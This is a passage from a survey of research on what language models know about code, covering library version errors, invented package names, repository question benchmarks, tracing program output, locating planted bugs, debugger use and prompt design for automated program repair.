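| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8 | 78.5 | 9.3 |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters | 80.2 | 68.9 | 11.3 |

The gap was widest for the newest versions, and the models' knowledge cutoffs did not explain it. Extended reasoning raised scores when the PyTorch tests were repeated with three models, but the gap still grew at the same rate from release to release. When models picked the wrong function, they usually picked a real one from the same library or made one up, and rarely picked one that existed only in another version. But 6 to 14 percent of the arguments they wrote from memory belonged to a different version of the function.

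In the fill-in task, Cipollone and colleagues found that adding a description of the missing function, with its name removed, raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points over the surrounding code alone. Adding the exact library version gave no further gain. They conclude that models benefit from documentation but not from version numbers. But the description mainly identifies which function the programmer wanted, as the generated comments did in the experiments by Jesse and colleagues. The gain therefore probably comes more from information about the function's purpose than from repaired knowledge of the library.

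Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, tested the effect of documentation more directly. They collected 270 API changes released after their 11 models' training data ended, and asked each model for a short program using the new version. Some prompts included only a note about the change, for example that SciPy had removed `scipy.histogram` and programmers should call `numpy.histogram` instead. Others also included the function's full documentation.

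With the note alone, about 75 percent of the programs used the updated function, and 43 percent of those ran, so roughly a third of all attempts worked. With the full documentation in the prompt, 66 percent of the programs that used the function ran. Prompting the models to reason and to check their own code added about 11 points. Wrong arguments were the most common cause of the remaining crashes. The models were old and mostly small, including CodeLlama and GPT-4o-mini, so current ones should follow documentation better.

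In *NovelAPIBench* (2026), usage examples of an unfamiliar function helped six open code models more than surface information about it, and documentation found by search was less useful than ideal documentation. Finding the right page doesn't guarantee success. *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025), a set of Python tasks that each specify a library version, describes a coding assistant with web search that failed to call a Bessel function correctly. Newer versions of PyTorch provide the function as `torch.special.i0`, but projects on versions that predate the `torch.special` module have to use SciPy's.

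A coding agent can read the installed library, and a call to a missing function fails as soon as it runs. But Cipollone and colleagues argue that a model looks something up only when it suspects a gap in its knowledge, and a familiar call that still runs gives it no reason to check. Deprecated functions, which still work but which maintainers plan to remove, are the clearest example. *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026) tested models on tasks where both a current and a deprecated function would run. The best customized model solved 26.8 percent of them using only current functions, and 31.7 percent when solutions using deprecated functions also counted. Both kinds of solution would pass a test suite.

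### Packages that do not exist

Models also invent names of packages that do not exist. Anyone can publish on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages, or on npm, its JavaScript counterpart, so an attacker can register a name that models tend to invent and wait for somebody to install the package. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave each of five models about 40,000 programming questions and checked the package names in their answers against the live registries. The share of package mentions that were invented ranged from 3.6 percent (Claude Haiku 4.5) to 5.0 percent (GPT-5.4-mini). A 2024 study using the same questions found averages of 5.2 percent for commercial models and 21.7 percent for open ones. The one open model in the new test, DeepSeek V3.2, had a rate of 4.8 percent. The best open models have therefore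 caught up with commercial ones, but the lowest rate is almost the same as GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59 percent in 2024. The questions have been public since January 2025, so newer models may have trained on them.

All five models invented the same 104 names, and 54 of these were one character away from a real package. An earlier version of the study reported 127 names, but it had wrongly counted 26 correct import statements. A Python package's name in the registry can differ from its name in code; PyYAML, for example, is imported as `yaml`. About 1 percent of the invented names became real packages within six months, and at least 23 names that the models suggested had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

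Small models that run on a user's own computer can do much worse. Raj and Sahu (2026) measured rates of invented names in *Names Can Hurt* and found 0 to 10 percent on routine requests and 40 to 73 percent on prompts designed to elicit them. Since a registry is a finite list, a program can also check names against it as the model writes them, as *PackMonitor* (2026) proposes. None of the fixes described so far adds a package, so invented packages probably matter less for repair than wrong arguments do.

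### Questions about a whole repository

A model can know Python and PyTorch without knowing how a particular project works. *SWE-QA* (Peng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) contains 720 questions about 15 open-source Python projects, including the 12 that supply SWE-bench's problems. One question is about how a documentation generator determines which class members to leave out. On average, an answer involves about nine functions in three files.

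Peng and colleagues took 127,415 questions that a language model had extracted from GitHub issues and sorted them into what, why, where and how questions. They turned these into templates and had a model fill the templates with details from each project. A model also drafted the reference answers from retrieved code, and experienced developers checked and revised them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 compares each answer with the reference and gives up to 20 points on each of five criteria. The table shows the results for GPT-5.1, first with only the question and then as an agent that could explore the repository through OpenHands, an open-source framework.

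| Criterion (out of 20) | Question only | With the repository |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 9.6 | 12.3 |
| Completeness | 7.4 | 11.6 |
| Relevance | 16.2 | 16.8 |
| Clarity | 16.9 | 15.6 |
| Reasoning | 11.3 | 14.5 |
| Total (out of 100) | 61.4 | 70.8 |

The total score overstates what the models know because it includes points for relevance and clarity. GPT-5.1 earned 33 of those 40 points without seeing any of the project's code, and exploring the repository did not raise that score. Exploring did raise its combined score for correctness and completeness, from 17 to 24 out of 40. On average, six models scored highest on questions about the reasons for a design (71.5) and lowest on questions about the overall architecture (61.8). Comments and documentation often state the reasons for a design, but a model has to piece together the architecture from many files.

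Some of the score without the repository must come from memory, since these are famous projects. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) found that replacing a project's own names affected SWE-QA scores more than any other way of disguising the code. In *SWE-QA-Pro*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) tried to exclude questions that models could answer from memory. They chose 26 lesser-known projects and dropped draft questions that three strong models answered well without the code. On the remaining 260, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 27.7 out of 50 without the repository and 40.7 with it. Part of that 13-point gap comes from the filtering, because Sonnet 4.5 was one of the three models.

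Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* uses stricter scoring. It has 124 questions by professional engineers about 11 projects in four languages, and answering them usually requires running the software. In one question, a user of a load-testing tool asks why connection times drop to zero after the first request and suspects a bug, but the tool is reusing the open connection. Experts list the facts a full answer must contain, about 12 per question, and an answer counts only if it has all of them. The top scores are 63 percent for Claude Opus 5, 60 percent for Claude Fable 5.1 and 59 percent for GPT-6 Astra. If a model got each fact right independently, a score of 63 percent would mean it got about 96 percent of them right.

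### Does this knowledge predict successful repair?

How well a model answers questions is only loosely related to how well it fixes bugs. When Scale Labs released its benchmark, models that solved more than 80 percent of SWE-bench problems answered only about 35 percent of its questions completely. By the same arithmetic, a model that answers 35 percent of the questions completely gets about 92 percent of the facts right, and a patch may need only a few of those facts. Ejaz and colleagues did not test repair, so their scores on definitions are not evidence for or against a link.

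A better test is to give a model knowledge and see whether it then fixes more bugs. In *Know Before Fix*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 116 SWE-bench problems that an agent running DeepSeek-V3.2 had failed to solve. A model that could see the hidden tests wrote one helpful question for each problem, and another model answered it from the files that the gold patch changes. With the question and answer added to the prompt, the agent solved 26 of the 116. This help was generous because the choice of files reveals where the bug is, and the agent might have solved some of the 26 on a second attempt without it.

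Lin and colleagues had five graduate students sort the 116 questions by the kind of knowledge needed to answer them. About 71 percent concerned how some part of the project behaves, 18 percent its interfaces and design conventions, and 8 percent where the relevant code is. Only 3 percent concerned outside libraries, protocols or the language itself. On these problems, models seldom lacked the kind of knowledge found in dictionaries or measured by library benchmarks. But the projects are popular Python ones, and the results might differ for a less common language or library.

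The next experiment used no privileged information. For each problem in SWE-bench Verified, a model wrote two questions from the issue alone, and separate agents searched the repository for the answers. With these answers, the share of solved problems rose from 66.4 to 70.8 percent with DeepSeek-V3.2 and from 58.4 to 62.2 percent with GPT-5-mini. The DeepSeek agent solved 44 problems it had failed before and failed 22 it had solved. If the answers made no difference, a split that uneven would occur about one time in a hundred.

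One of the 44 was a bug in Sphinx, a documentation tool, that misprinted parameters with types such as `dict(str, str)`. The code separated the type from the parameter's name at the first space, which here falls inside the parentheses. Without help, the agent followed keywords from the issue, edited four files in 117 steps and never opened the one with the bug. One of the questions was how Sphinx extracts the type, and the answer gave the right file and line. With this help, the agent fixed the bug in 52 steps.

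Most of the 22 new failures happened even though the answers were accurate. Human reviewers checked 232 question-and-answer pairs and found the central claim wrong in only two. In 17 of the 22 failures, the answers were helpful or neutral, but the agent took a correct clue too far, made only part of the fix or changed things it should have left alone. In the other five, the answers pointed the agent to related code that did not contain the bug. When Lin and colleagues replaced the questions and answers with a proposed diagnosis and fix, the agent solved 66.0 percent of the problems, slightly fewer than with no help.

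## Can models work out what code does and which line is wrong?

Most of the questions that Lin and colleagues found useful to a failing agent were about how some part of the project behaves. In a program of ten or twenty lines, a model doesn't need to look this up. If it can follow the code line by line, it can work out what the code does, and if it also has a description of what the program should do, it can look for the line where the code departs from that description.

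### Predicting the output

*CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024) measures how well models follow code by giving them a short Python function and an input and asking for the output. To build the test, the researchers had Code Llama 34B, an open model, write about 102,000 functions built around 69 standard operations on text, lists and dictionaries. They ran the functions to get the true outputs, dropped any that needed real arithmetic or a long computation, and drew 800 functions of 3 to 13 lines from the rest.

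In two examples, GPT-4 lost track of a program's state, meaning the values its variables hold at a given moment. The first function strips every `a` from the end of a text and then every `e`. Given `xxxxaaee`, the first step does nothing because the text ends in `e`, and the second leaves `xxxxaa`. GPT-4 answered `xxxx`, the result of doing the steps in the opposite order. The second function adds elements to a list while counting positions from the end of that list, so the positions shift as the list grows. GPT-4 answered as if the list stayed the same length.

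On CRUXEval, Code Llama 34B predicted 46 percent of the outputs correctly. GPT-4 predicted 63 percent, and 81 percent when the prompt asked it to reason step by step. A model's skill at writing code was a poor guide to how well it could follow code. WizardCoder, a version of Code Llama trained further on text from GPT models, scored 73 percent on HumanEval, a test of writing short functions, while Code Llama scored 54 percent. But WizardCoder did no better than Code Llama on CRUXEval.

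A year later, models that reason before they answer had nearly solved the benchmark. *CodeCrash* (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reported scores of 93 percent for QwQ-32B, 95 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and 98 percent for OpenAI's o3-mini. All three lost less than 2 points when the code had meaningless names, convoluted conditions and dead code, which never runs. o3-mini was more easily misled by comments that gave a plausible but wrong account of the result. At its highest reasoning setting, it lost 13 points on CRUXEval and 28 on a set of human-written solutions from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ lost about 2 points at most, although QwQ sometimes worked out the right answer and then kept doubting it. In one case its reasoning ended with "Hmm" repeated more than 12,000 times.

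CRUXEval's functions finish after a few steps. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) uses 371 Python and C++ programs, mostly solutions to hard contest problems, and pairs a short run of each program with a longer one. One program loops once over a string of zeros and ones and updates a few running totals at each character. The short input has five characters and the long one has 1,002. Besides the output, models must predict the values of chosen variables partway through the loop and just after it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from GPT-5.6 Sol, which could not run code.

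| Question | High reasoning | Minimal reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Output for the short input | 93.0 | 46.2 |
| Output for the long input | 77.0 | 32.9 |
| Variables partway through the loop | 65.5 | 7.8 |
| Variables after the loop | 63.5 | 12.6 |

Without reasoning, which lets a model write down intermediate values, GPT-5.6 Sol scored about the same as Code Llama had on much simpler functions. The drop on long inputs is harder to interpret, because a longer input can also contain larger numbers and make the program take different branches. On 30 inputs to one routine from NetworkX, a Python library for graphs, the best model answered 6 of 120 questions.

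An agent that needs such a value can run the program, so tracing by hand may matter less for repair than these scores suggest. The same paper cites an experiment on Meta's Code World Model. Training an 8-billion-parameter version on records of running Python programs raised its CRUXEval score from 44.6 to 73.9 percent, but its SWE-bench Verified score went from 18.6 to 18.4 percent.

### Planted bugs in longer programs

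For *Assessing the Impact of Code Changes on the Fault Localizability* (2025, revised 2026), Haroon, Khan and colleagues collected 637 Python and 670 Java programs of at least 50 lines, each with a plain-English description. They planted one-line bugs of four kinds: a wrong arithmetic operator, a wrong Boolean operator, a loop that runs one step too many or too few, and a `return` that ends a function early. They then gave ten models the description and the program and asked for the number of the faulty line. Some descriptions were too vague to identify the faulty line, so they kept a task only if at least one model solved it.

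Even on these tasks, most models found fewer than half of the bugs. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest Claude model and among the strongest overall, found 32 to 59 percent in Python, depending on the kind of bug, and 32 to 83 percent in Java. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, found 6 to 16 percent.

For every bug that a model had found, Haroon and colleagues then changed the program without changing its behaviour and asked the same model again. They added misleading comments, misleading variable names or dead code, and in Java they also shuffled the order of the functions. This brought the total to 750,013 tasks. The models missed 78 percent of the bugs they had found before. On average they still found 29 percent with misleading names, 26 percent with misleading comments and 20 percent with dead code.

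One program places queens on a chessboard so that no two attack each other. Its safety check should scan a diagonal down to the bottom row, but a planted bug stops the scan one row early, so it misses any queen in the bottom row. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found the faulty line. Haroon and colleagues then renamed the main function `howManyQueens`, renamed the board `final_result` in the safety check, and added a comment there that wrongly described the function as counting queens. After these changes, Claude blamed a harmless line elsewhere that adds an empty list to the results.

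Some of the 78 percent may have nothing to do with the rewriting, because models don't give the same answer every time and Haroon and colleagues retested only the bugs that a model had already found. If a model had a 40 percent chance of finding each bug, then on a second attempt it would miss about 60 percent of the bugs it had found the first time, even with the code unchanged. They don't describe retesting the models on unchanged code. This objection doesn't apply to their finding that models find fewer bugs as the number of changes grows. In Python, the models found 43 percent of the bugs after one change of a given kind and 29 percent after eight. In Java, the figures were 16 and 9 percent.

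### Planted bugs in short programs

Daxerer, Glock and colleagues ran a similar experiment in October 2026 and got a very different result (*Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?*). They started with correct Python solutions to 150 LeetCode problems and kept the 144 that passed their checks. The median solution had 8 lines for easy problems, 11 for medium and 19 for hard. They planted 610 one-line bugs of five kinds, including a wrong variable and a function that returns a constant.

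One of the problems is to find the best profit from buying a share and selling it later. The solution goes through the prices, keeps track of the lowest so far and subtracts it from the current price. The planted bug adds the two numbers instead.

Daxerer and colleagues rewrote every program in five ways. One replaced variable names with single letters. Another split statements into pieces and disguised constants, so that `0` became `(7 - 7)`. A third inserted dead code, conditions that are always true, and comments such as "WARNING: do not modify". A fourth restructured loops and wrapped conditions in double negatives, and the last combined most of these changes. They ran the tests on each result and kept it only if the rewritten correct version still passed, the buggy version failed in exactly the same way as before, and undoing the planted edit fixed it. This left 3,022 rewritten programs.

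The models were Sol 6.1 and Luna 6, both from OpenAI, and Qwen 3.8, an open model with 27 billion parameters. Each read the problem description and the code, and was told that the code contained one injected bug. Without running anything, Luna 6 found 98.2 percent of the bugs in the original programs and 96.7 percent in the rewritten ones. Qwen 3.8 found 98.8 and 97.9 percent, and Sol 6.1 found 99.9 percent in both.

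Renaming and inserted clutter made almost no difference, even though the clutter made a typical program five times as long. Luna 6 and Qwen 3.8 lost accuracy mainly on programs whose loops and conditions had been restructured, and by at most 3.8 points there. In about 70 percent of their new errors on those programs, the models picked a doubly negated condition as the faulty line, although such conditions made up less than 8 percent of the lines. These conditions are correct but odd, and one kind of planted bug added or removed a negation, so a model looking for tampering might well pick them. Surprisal has a similar problem, because it also rates unusual code as suspicious whether or not the code is wrong.

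### Why the two results differ

| | Haroon and colleagues | Daxerer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Ten, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Sol 6.1, Luna 6, Qwen 3.8 |
| Programs | Python and Java, 250 lines on average | Python, usually under 25 lines |
| Description | Plain English, of varying precision | A LeetCode problem statement |
| Rewriting | Misleading names and comments, dead code, reordered functions | Neutral names and comments, dead code, split statements, restructured loops |
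| Bugs found before rewriting | 4 to 83 percent, by model and kind of bug | 98.2 to 99.9 percent |
| Bugs found after rewriting | 22 percent of those found before | 96.7 to 99.9 percent of all |

The scoring method cannot explain the gap. On the two sets of programs where Luna 6 had the most trouble, it gave 91 wrong answers about bugs it had found both times in the original code. These were about 4 percent of its attempts, compared with the 78 percent that Haroon and colleagues measured.

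Newer models probably account for much of the difference between the two studies. Both inserted dead code, which hurt the older models more than any other insertion but lowered the newer models' scores by at most a point. This improvement was hard to predict from the older results, since Haroon and colleagues found gains of only 1 to 2 points between successive versions of Gemini and Claude.

Program length may matter as much. Even with clutter, a typical program in the newer study had about 65 lines, close to the minimum in the older one. The studies also used different kinds of dead code. Haroon and colleagues had the model under test write it, and it could look relevant. In a self-driving car simulation, they planted a bug in the code that moves the car vertically and added an unreachable function for inspecting sensor readings. The model wrongly identified a line in that function as the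 bug.

The car example also shows what the descriptions leave open. The faulty line adds `self.change_y - 1` to the car's position where the original added `self.change_y`. An offset of one can be legitimate in a graphics program, so unless the description mentions it, a reader can only guess from the surrounding code that the `- 1` doesn't belong. A LeetCode statement, by contrast, defines the right output for every allowed input and gives examples, so every planted bug contradicts the statement.

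LeetCode problems are also very well known. Those in the newer study probably all date from before July 2024, and they come from a collection made for training models. A model may find the faulty line without tracing the program, by recalling the usual solution or writing one from the description, then looking for the line that differs. Rewriting the code doesn't prevent this, because the problem description stays the same.

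Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time, so the size of each effect is unknown. The largest gap in the newer evidence is misleading comments, which Daxerer and colleagues didn't use. In the earlier CodeCrash experiments, false hints hurt one strong reasoning model badly but barely affected two others.

Both studies also make the task easier than ordinary debugging by telling the model that one line has a bug and roughly what the program should do. Four of the five kinds of bug in the newer study match patterns that cover about a quarter of 73,013 real Python bugs in an earlier collection. Many other bugs involve several lines or missing code. *Large Language Models for Fault Localization* (2025) tested models on real Java files from Defects4J. Given ten attempts per file, the models found all the faulty lines in fewer than 10 percent of the files that had three or more. Adding the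 bug report helped mostly in files with one or two faulty lines. Those models are now old, and nobody seems to have repeated the test with current ones.

### Position and length

Haroon and colleagues planted bugs at random places within all four quarters of each program. Of the bugs that the models located correctly, 56 percent were in the first quarter and 6 percent in the last. A model that was equally accurate throughout the program should have had about 25 percent in each quarter.

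Rafi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Order Matters!*, produced the same bias by changing only the order of the input. They gave GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-Chat a failing test, its error trace and a list of the methods the test had run, and asked for the ten most suspicious methods. The models ranked the faulty method first for 57 percent of the Java bugs when it headed the list, and for 20 percent when the list was reversed and it came last. For Python bugs, accuracy fell from 38 percent to about 3. A tendency to pick the first method would raise accuracy in the first order and lower it in the second, so the models' real ability probably lies in between. Renaming the methods did not remove the bias, so memory of the benchmark is an unlikely cause. Splitting the list into groups of ten nearly removed it, leaving a one-point difference between the two orders in Java, compared with 22 points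 for groups of 50.

The effects of position and length are easy to confuse because a bug can only appear far into a file if the file is long. *Large Language Models for In-File Vulnerability Localization* (2025) varied the two separately for security flaws and found that both hurt performance, but position mattered more. The effect of length also differed greatly between models of the same period. In *Bug In the Code Stack* (2024), which hides a bug in Python code of increasing length, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 82 percent at 500 tokens to 74 percent at 16,000, while Claude 3 Opus's fell from 84 percent to 18 percent.

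Reasoning may have removed most of the position bias. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that models performed almost equally well wherever the relevant information was if they reasoned at length before answering. However, it tested general questions rather than code, and models with fewer than 32 billion parameters were generally more biased.

Nobody seems to have replicated the near-perfect localization results on programs of several hundred lines, and the nearest evidence is mixed. *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing* (2026) put large amounts of repository code into one prompt. The two small models it tested often returned malformed patches, even when the prompt contained the right files, but this is weak evidence about the strongest models. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) used coding agents with stronger models,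 and the security flaws these agents missed tended to be in longer files than the flaws they found.

Wu, Qiang and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *BuggyMLE*. They had an agent plant bugs in 22 multi-file machine-learning projects, then asked 14 models, which could run the code, to repair them without any description of the bugs. With one bug per project, the best model repaired 95 percent of the projects. In the hardest version, with around 50 bugs per project, the best result was 9 percent.

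The fall from 95 to 9 percent may only reflect the larger number of bugs, without each bug being any harder to find. If a model repaired each bug independently 95 percent of the time, it would repair all 50 in a project about 8 percent of the time. The result for single bugs suggests that the best models can find one planted bug in a whole project when they can run the code, but it doesn't show whether they could do so by reading alone.

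### Does a debugger help?

A debugger pauses a program at a chosen line and lets the user step through it while looking at the variables. It supplies the information that models lose track of when they trace long executions without running the code, so Daxerer and colleagues repeated their experiment with two kinds of help. In one setting, the model could write and run short scripts or use a debugger if it chose to. In the other, it had the same tools and was told to use them before deciding. The table shows the percentage of bugs found in the rewritten programs.

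| Model | No tools | Tools optional | Tools encouraged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol 6.1 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Qwen 3.8 | 97.9 | 99.1 | 99.2 |
| Luna 6 | 96.7 | 98.2 | 98.8 |

Encouraging tool use removed 63 percent of Luna 6's errors and 61 percent of Qwen 3.8's, bringing both models back to their accuracy on the original programs. Sol 6.1 had almost no errors to remove. Running the code is a good way to dispel suspicion of a double negative, because it shows that the condition does what it should.

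On the rewritten programs, encouraging models to use the tools multiplied the number of tokens by 14.7 to 27.0, depending on the model, and the time by 5.3 to 7.7. The price rose less, by a factor of 3.4 to 5.0, because providers charge less for text that a model has already processed. Sol 6.1, a stronger model, found more bugs without tools than Qwen 3.8 did when encouraged to use a debugger. Sol took about 5 seconds per program and cost $3.41 per thousand programs, compared with nearly six minutes and about $26 for Qwen.

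When the models could choose how to work, they rarely stepped through the code, using the debugger in only 0.2 to 6.2 percent of attempts on the rewritten programs. Sol 6.1 and Qwen 3.8 nearly always ran a script instead, usually one that called the program on a chosen input and printed the result. Luna 6 answered without using any tool 88 percent of the time. Even so, Qwen 3.8 kept all of its gain and Luna 6 kept 1.5 of its 2.1 points, though roughly half of Luna 6's gain came from attempts in which it ran nothing, so some of it may be chance. Few of the scripts checked the output against the examples in the problem description, the obvious way to use a precise specification.

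A debugger can add little on programs this short. It might help more in a real repository, where the relevant state can pass through many files, but early results there depended on the model. In *debug-gym* (2025), access to pdb, Python's standard debugger, lowered GPT-4o's repair rate on a subset of SWE-bench and raised the rates of reasoning models such as o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Adding a debugger also gives the agent one more tool to choose from, which can change its behaviour in other ways. Magnuson, Kitanidis and Lee (2026), in *Pdb or Not to Be*, avoided this by replacing the shell with a debugger. One agent debugged through a shell and could run any command. The other had pdb instead, and could run limited Python scripts for setup. The pdb agent had edited files blindly in early trials, so in the main experiment it could not edit anything until it had used the debugger successfully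 at least once. The agents were otherwise the same. Two open models, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B, attempted all 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified three times with each agent.

The shell agent solved more problems with both models, but in any single pair of runs the debugger agent also solved some that the shell agent had missed. That could mean that the tools suit different bugs, or just that agents succeed on different problems from one run to the next. To find out, Magnuson and colleagues compared a pair made of one run from each agent with a pair of shell runs. If the shell agent solved a problem in s of its three runs and the debugger agent in d of its three, the chance that a mixed pair solves it is

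1 − (3 − s)(3 − d)/9.

For a problem that the shell agent solved twice and the debugger agent once, this gives 1 − (1 × 2)/9, or about 78 percent. The table shows the averages over all 500 problems.

| Runs | Nemotron-3-Ultra | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| One with the shell | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| One with the debugger | 49.6% | 40.3% |
| Two with the shell | 62.7% | 64.7% |
| One with each | 60.3% | 60.0% |
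| Two with the debugger | 55.9% | 47.8% |

A second run with the shell helped more than a run with the debugger, so most of the apparent specialization was luck. In a separate test, also giving the shell agent a debugger did not improve its results.

Training may explain part of the shell's advantage. These models have probably seen far more shell sessions than debugger sessions, and SWE-bench Verified is listed as a source of Nemotron's post-training data. The benchmark also has few bugs for which a debugger should be most useful. Only 22 of its 500 gold patches touch three or more files, too few for Magnuson and colleagues to tell whether the debugger helps with larger bugs.

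## How is the knowledge drawn out by prompts and feedback?

A model with a debugger chooses what to inspect, but most repair pipelines collect information in advance and include it in a prompt for a patch. Researchers who test these pipelines usually tell the model which function contains the bug so they can measure repair separately from localization.

Assuming that the model is given the buggy function is generous, though less so than assuming it is given the exact line. *The Fact Selection Problem in LLM-Based Program Repair* (Parasaram, Yan and colleagues, 2024) reports that in BugsInPy, a collection of 501 real bugs from 17 Python projects, the Ochiai formula ranked the buggy line 2,502nd on average and the buggy function 22nd. In *Exploring Generalizable Automated Program Repair with Large Language Models*, Campos, Shariffdeen and colleagues (2025) found that repair rates fall steeply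 when an automatic tool has to find the function.

### What goes into the prompt

The simplest prompt contains the buggy function and a request for a corrected version of the whole function. The model has to find the wrong line itself, but it can change several lines at once. About 70 percent of the bugs in BugsInPy need changes in only one function, and 65 percent of those need changes to more than one line.

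Researchers can add example fixes for other bugs to the prompt, as Xia, Wei and Zhang did when they gave Codex two, or they can describe the bug. *An Analysis of the Automatic Bug Fixing Performance of ChatGPT* (2023) tested ChatGPT on QuixBugs, a set of 40 short programs with one small bug each. The researchers asked ChatGPT again about the programs it had failed to fix, and gave it a hint about the bug whenever it failed again. It fixed three more programs on the second attempt without a hint and nine more with one, for a total of 31. So a quarter of the improvement came from trying again, and that gain is easy to mistake for a benefit of the hints.

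A failing test and its error message are more practical than a hint, because a program can collect them. Campos and colleagues gave 13 models bugs in Java, JavaScript, Python and PHP, once with the code alone and once with the error messages from the failing tests. The messages helped every model.

The benefit of asking for an explanation before the fix is less certain. *Hierarchical Knowledge Injection for Improving LLM-based Program Repair* (Ehsani, Parra and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study in which step-by-step prompting made little difference to bug fixing. Parasaram and colleagues saw GPT-3.5 reason correctly about a bug and then fail to change the function.

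### Propose, test, retry

AlphaRepair generated up to 5,000 patches from the same starting point, and the failure of one patch had no effect on the next. Xia and Zhang (2023), in *Keep the Conversation Going*, replaced this with a conversation. Their tool, ChatRepair, sends ChatGPT the buggy code with the failing test and its error message. It runs the tests on the patch that comes back and replies with whatever went wrong. Later pipelines use nearly the same loop, which Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CausalRepair*, write out in roughly this form:

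```
repeat up to m times:
    start again from the original buggy function
    clear the history
    repeat up to n times:
        if this is the first try:
            prompt = buggy function + failing test + error
        else:
            prompt = history + latest failure
        patch = model(prompt)
        if patch passes all tests:
            ask the model for variants of patch
            return patch and every variant that passes
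        add patch and its failure to the history
give up
```

The history helps the model avoid patches that have already failed, but the outer loop discards it from time to time because a conversation can get stuck on a wrong idea. CausalRepair uses m = 5 and n = 3 and asks for ten variants, so it tests at most 25 patches per bug.

ChatRepair correctly fixed 162 of 337 Defects4J bugs at $0.42 each. It beat the best earlier tools by 15 bugs on the older part of the benchmark and by 17 on the newer part.

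Xia and Zhang describe a bug in code that prints JavaScript strings. The code wrote the null character as `\0`, and the developers changed this to `\000`. The longer form is rare, and nothing else in the function resembles it, so the code alone gives a model little basis for producing it. But the failing test compares the output with a string that contains `\000`, so a model given the test can copy the longer form from it.

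The loop ends by requesting variants because the first patch to pass the tests may still be wrong. Without variants, CausalRepair found passing patches for 365 bugs, of which 260 were correct. With them, the number of correct fixes rose to 313, while the number of bugs with a passing patch stayed the same. The variant request contains no new facts about the bug, so the model must already have been able to write the 53 additional correct patches. A developer would still have to pick the right patch from the list, since such studies generally count a bug as fixed if any passing patch is correct.

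### Which facts help

Parasaram and colleagues tested seven kinds of information, which they call facts, on 314 bugs from BugsInPy:

- the class that contains the buggy function
- the signatures of the functions it calls
- the failing test
- the error message
- the values of its variables during the failing run
- the values those variables should have had
- the GitHub issue

They wrote more than 19,000 prompts with different combinations of these facts and collected 15 responses to each from GPT-3.5. If c of n responses pass the tests, the estimated chance that at least one of k attempts would pass is

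pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 4 passing responses out of 15, pass@1 is 4/15, or 27 percent, and pass@3 is 1 − 165/455, or 64 percent.

One bug was in `read_json`, a function in the data analysis library pandas. When the caller did not choose a text encoding, the function used the computer's default. A two-line fix sets the encoding to UTF-8 in that case. The function does not look wrong, because using the default encoding is legitimate. The issue report explains where the default comes from and that it may not be UTF-8.

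| Information given with the function | Patches that passed, out of 15 | Correct patches |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| All the facts | 4 | 2 |
| Variable values and the issue | 12 | 11 |

The same pattern appeared across the benchmark, where the model needed each fact to fix at least one bug. But on 157 of the bugs, prompts containing all the facts fixed 12 fewer bugs than prompts containing the best smaller set, and Llama 3 showed a similar decline. No single set worked well for all bugs, so Parasaram and colleagues trained a small statistical model to choose the facts for each bug. On the other 157 bugs, this approach fixed 11 more than the best single set.

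One of the seven facts, the values that the variables should have had, reveals part of the answer. These values are useful in principle, and there are methods for calculating them from the buggy program and its tests, but those methods didn't work on BugsInPy. Parasaram and colleagues instead ran the corrected version of each program and recorded its values, which is impossible for a bug that hasn't been fixed.

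GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 were also weak at using long prompts, and extra text should affect current models less. But CausalRepair, which mostly used the stronger DeepSeek-V3, also did better with less text.

### Information from the rest of the project

Ehsani and colleagues used the same 314 bugs but added information in three layers. The first layer contains most of the facts above, including the values from the corrected program. The second adds related files, the code that the function calls or that calls it, and the last change to the function. The third adds extracts from the documentation and from past issues and their fixes. They gave each model ten attempts per layer and added the next layer only for bugs that remained unsolved.

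| Information in the prompt | Llama 3.3, bugs fixed | GPT-4o-mini, bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| About the bug | 207 | 197 |
| Plus the repository | 235 | 221 |
| Plus documentation and past issues | 250 | 229 |

Llama improved even in the hardest categories, going from 16 to 23 fixes among the 28 bugs in graphical interfaces, and from 117 to 142 among the 187 "program anomalies", which are logic errors such as wrong return values and crashes. Program anomalies made up 45 of the 64 bugs that Llama never fixed, but they were also 60 percent of the benchmark. Bugs that at least one model failed to fix were in longer functions, averaging 65 lines compared with 50 for the rest.

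Ehsani and colleagues gave the models ten more attempts at each unsolved bug along with the new information, but did not repeat the old prompts as a control. If a model has a 3 percent chance of fixing a bug on each attempt, ten more attempts will fix it about 26 percent of the time. With the second layer of information, Llama fixed 28 of the 107 remaining bugs, also 26 percent. Retries alone could therefore explain the whole gain, although the individual cases suggest that they don't.

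In one of these cases, a function in Luigi, a tool for scheduling data jobs, had to create a scheduler with its task history switched off. Llama's first attempt had the right idea and lacked only the setting's name, so it used an invented variable, `self._config`. Once the prompt included the scheduler's class from elsewhere in the project, which contains the name, Llama set `record_task_history` to false.

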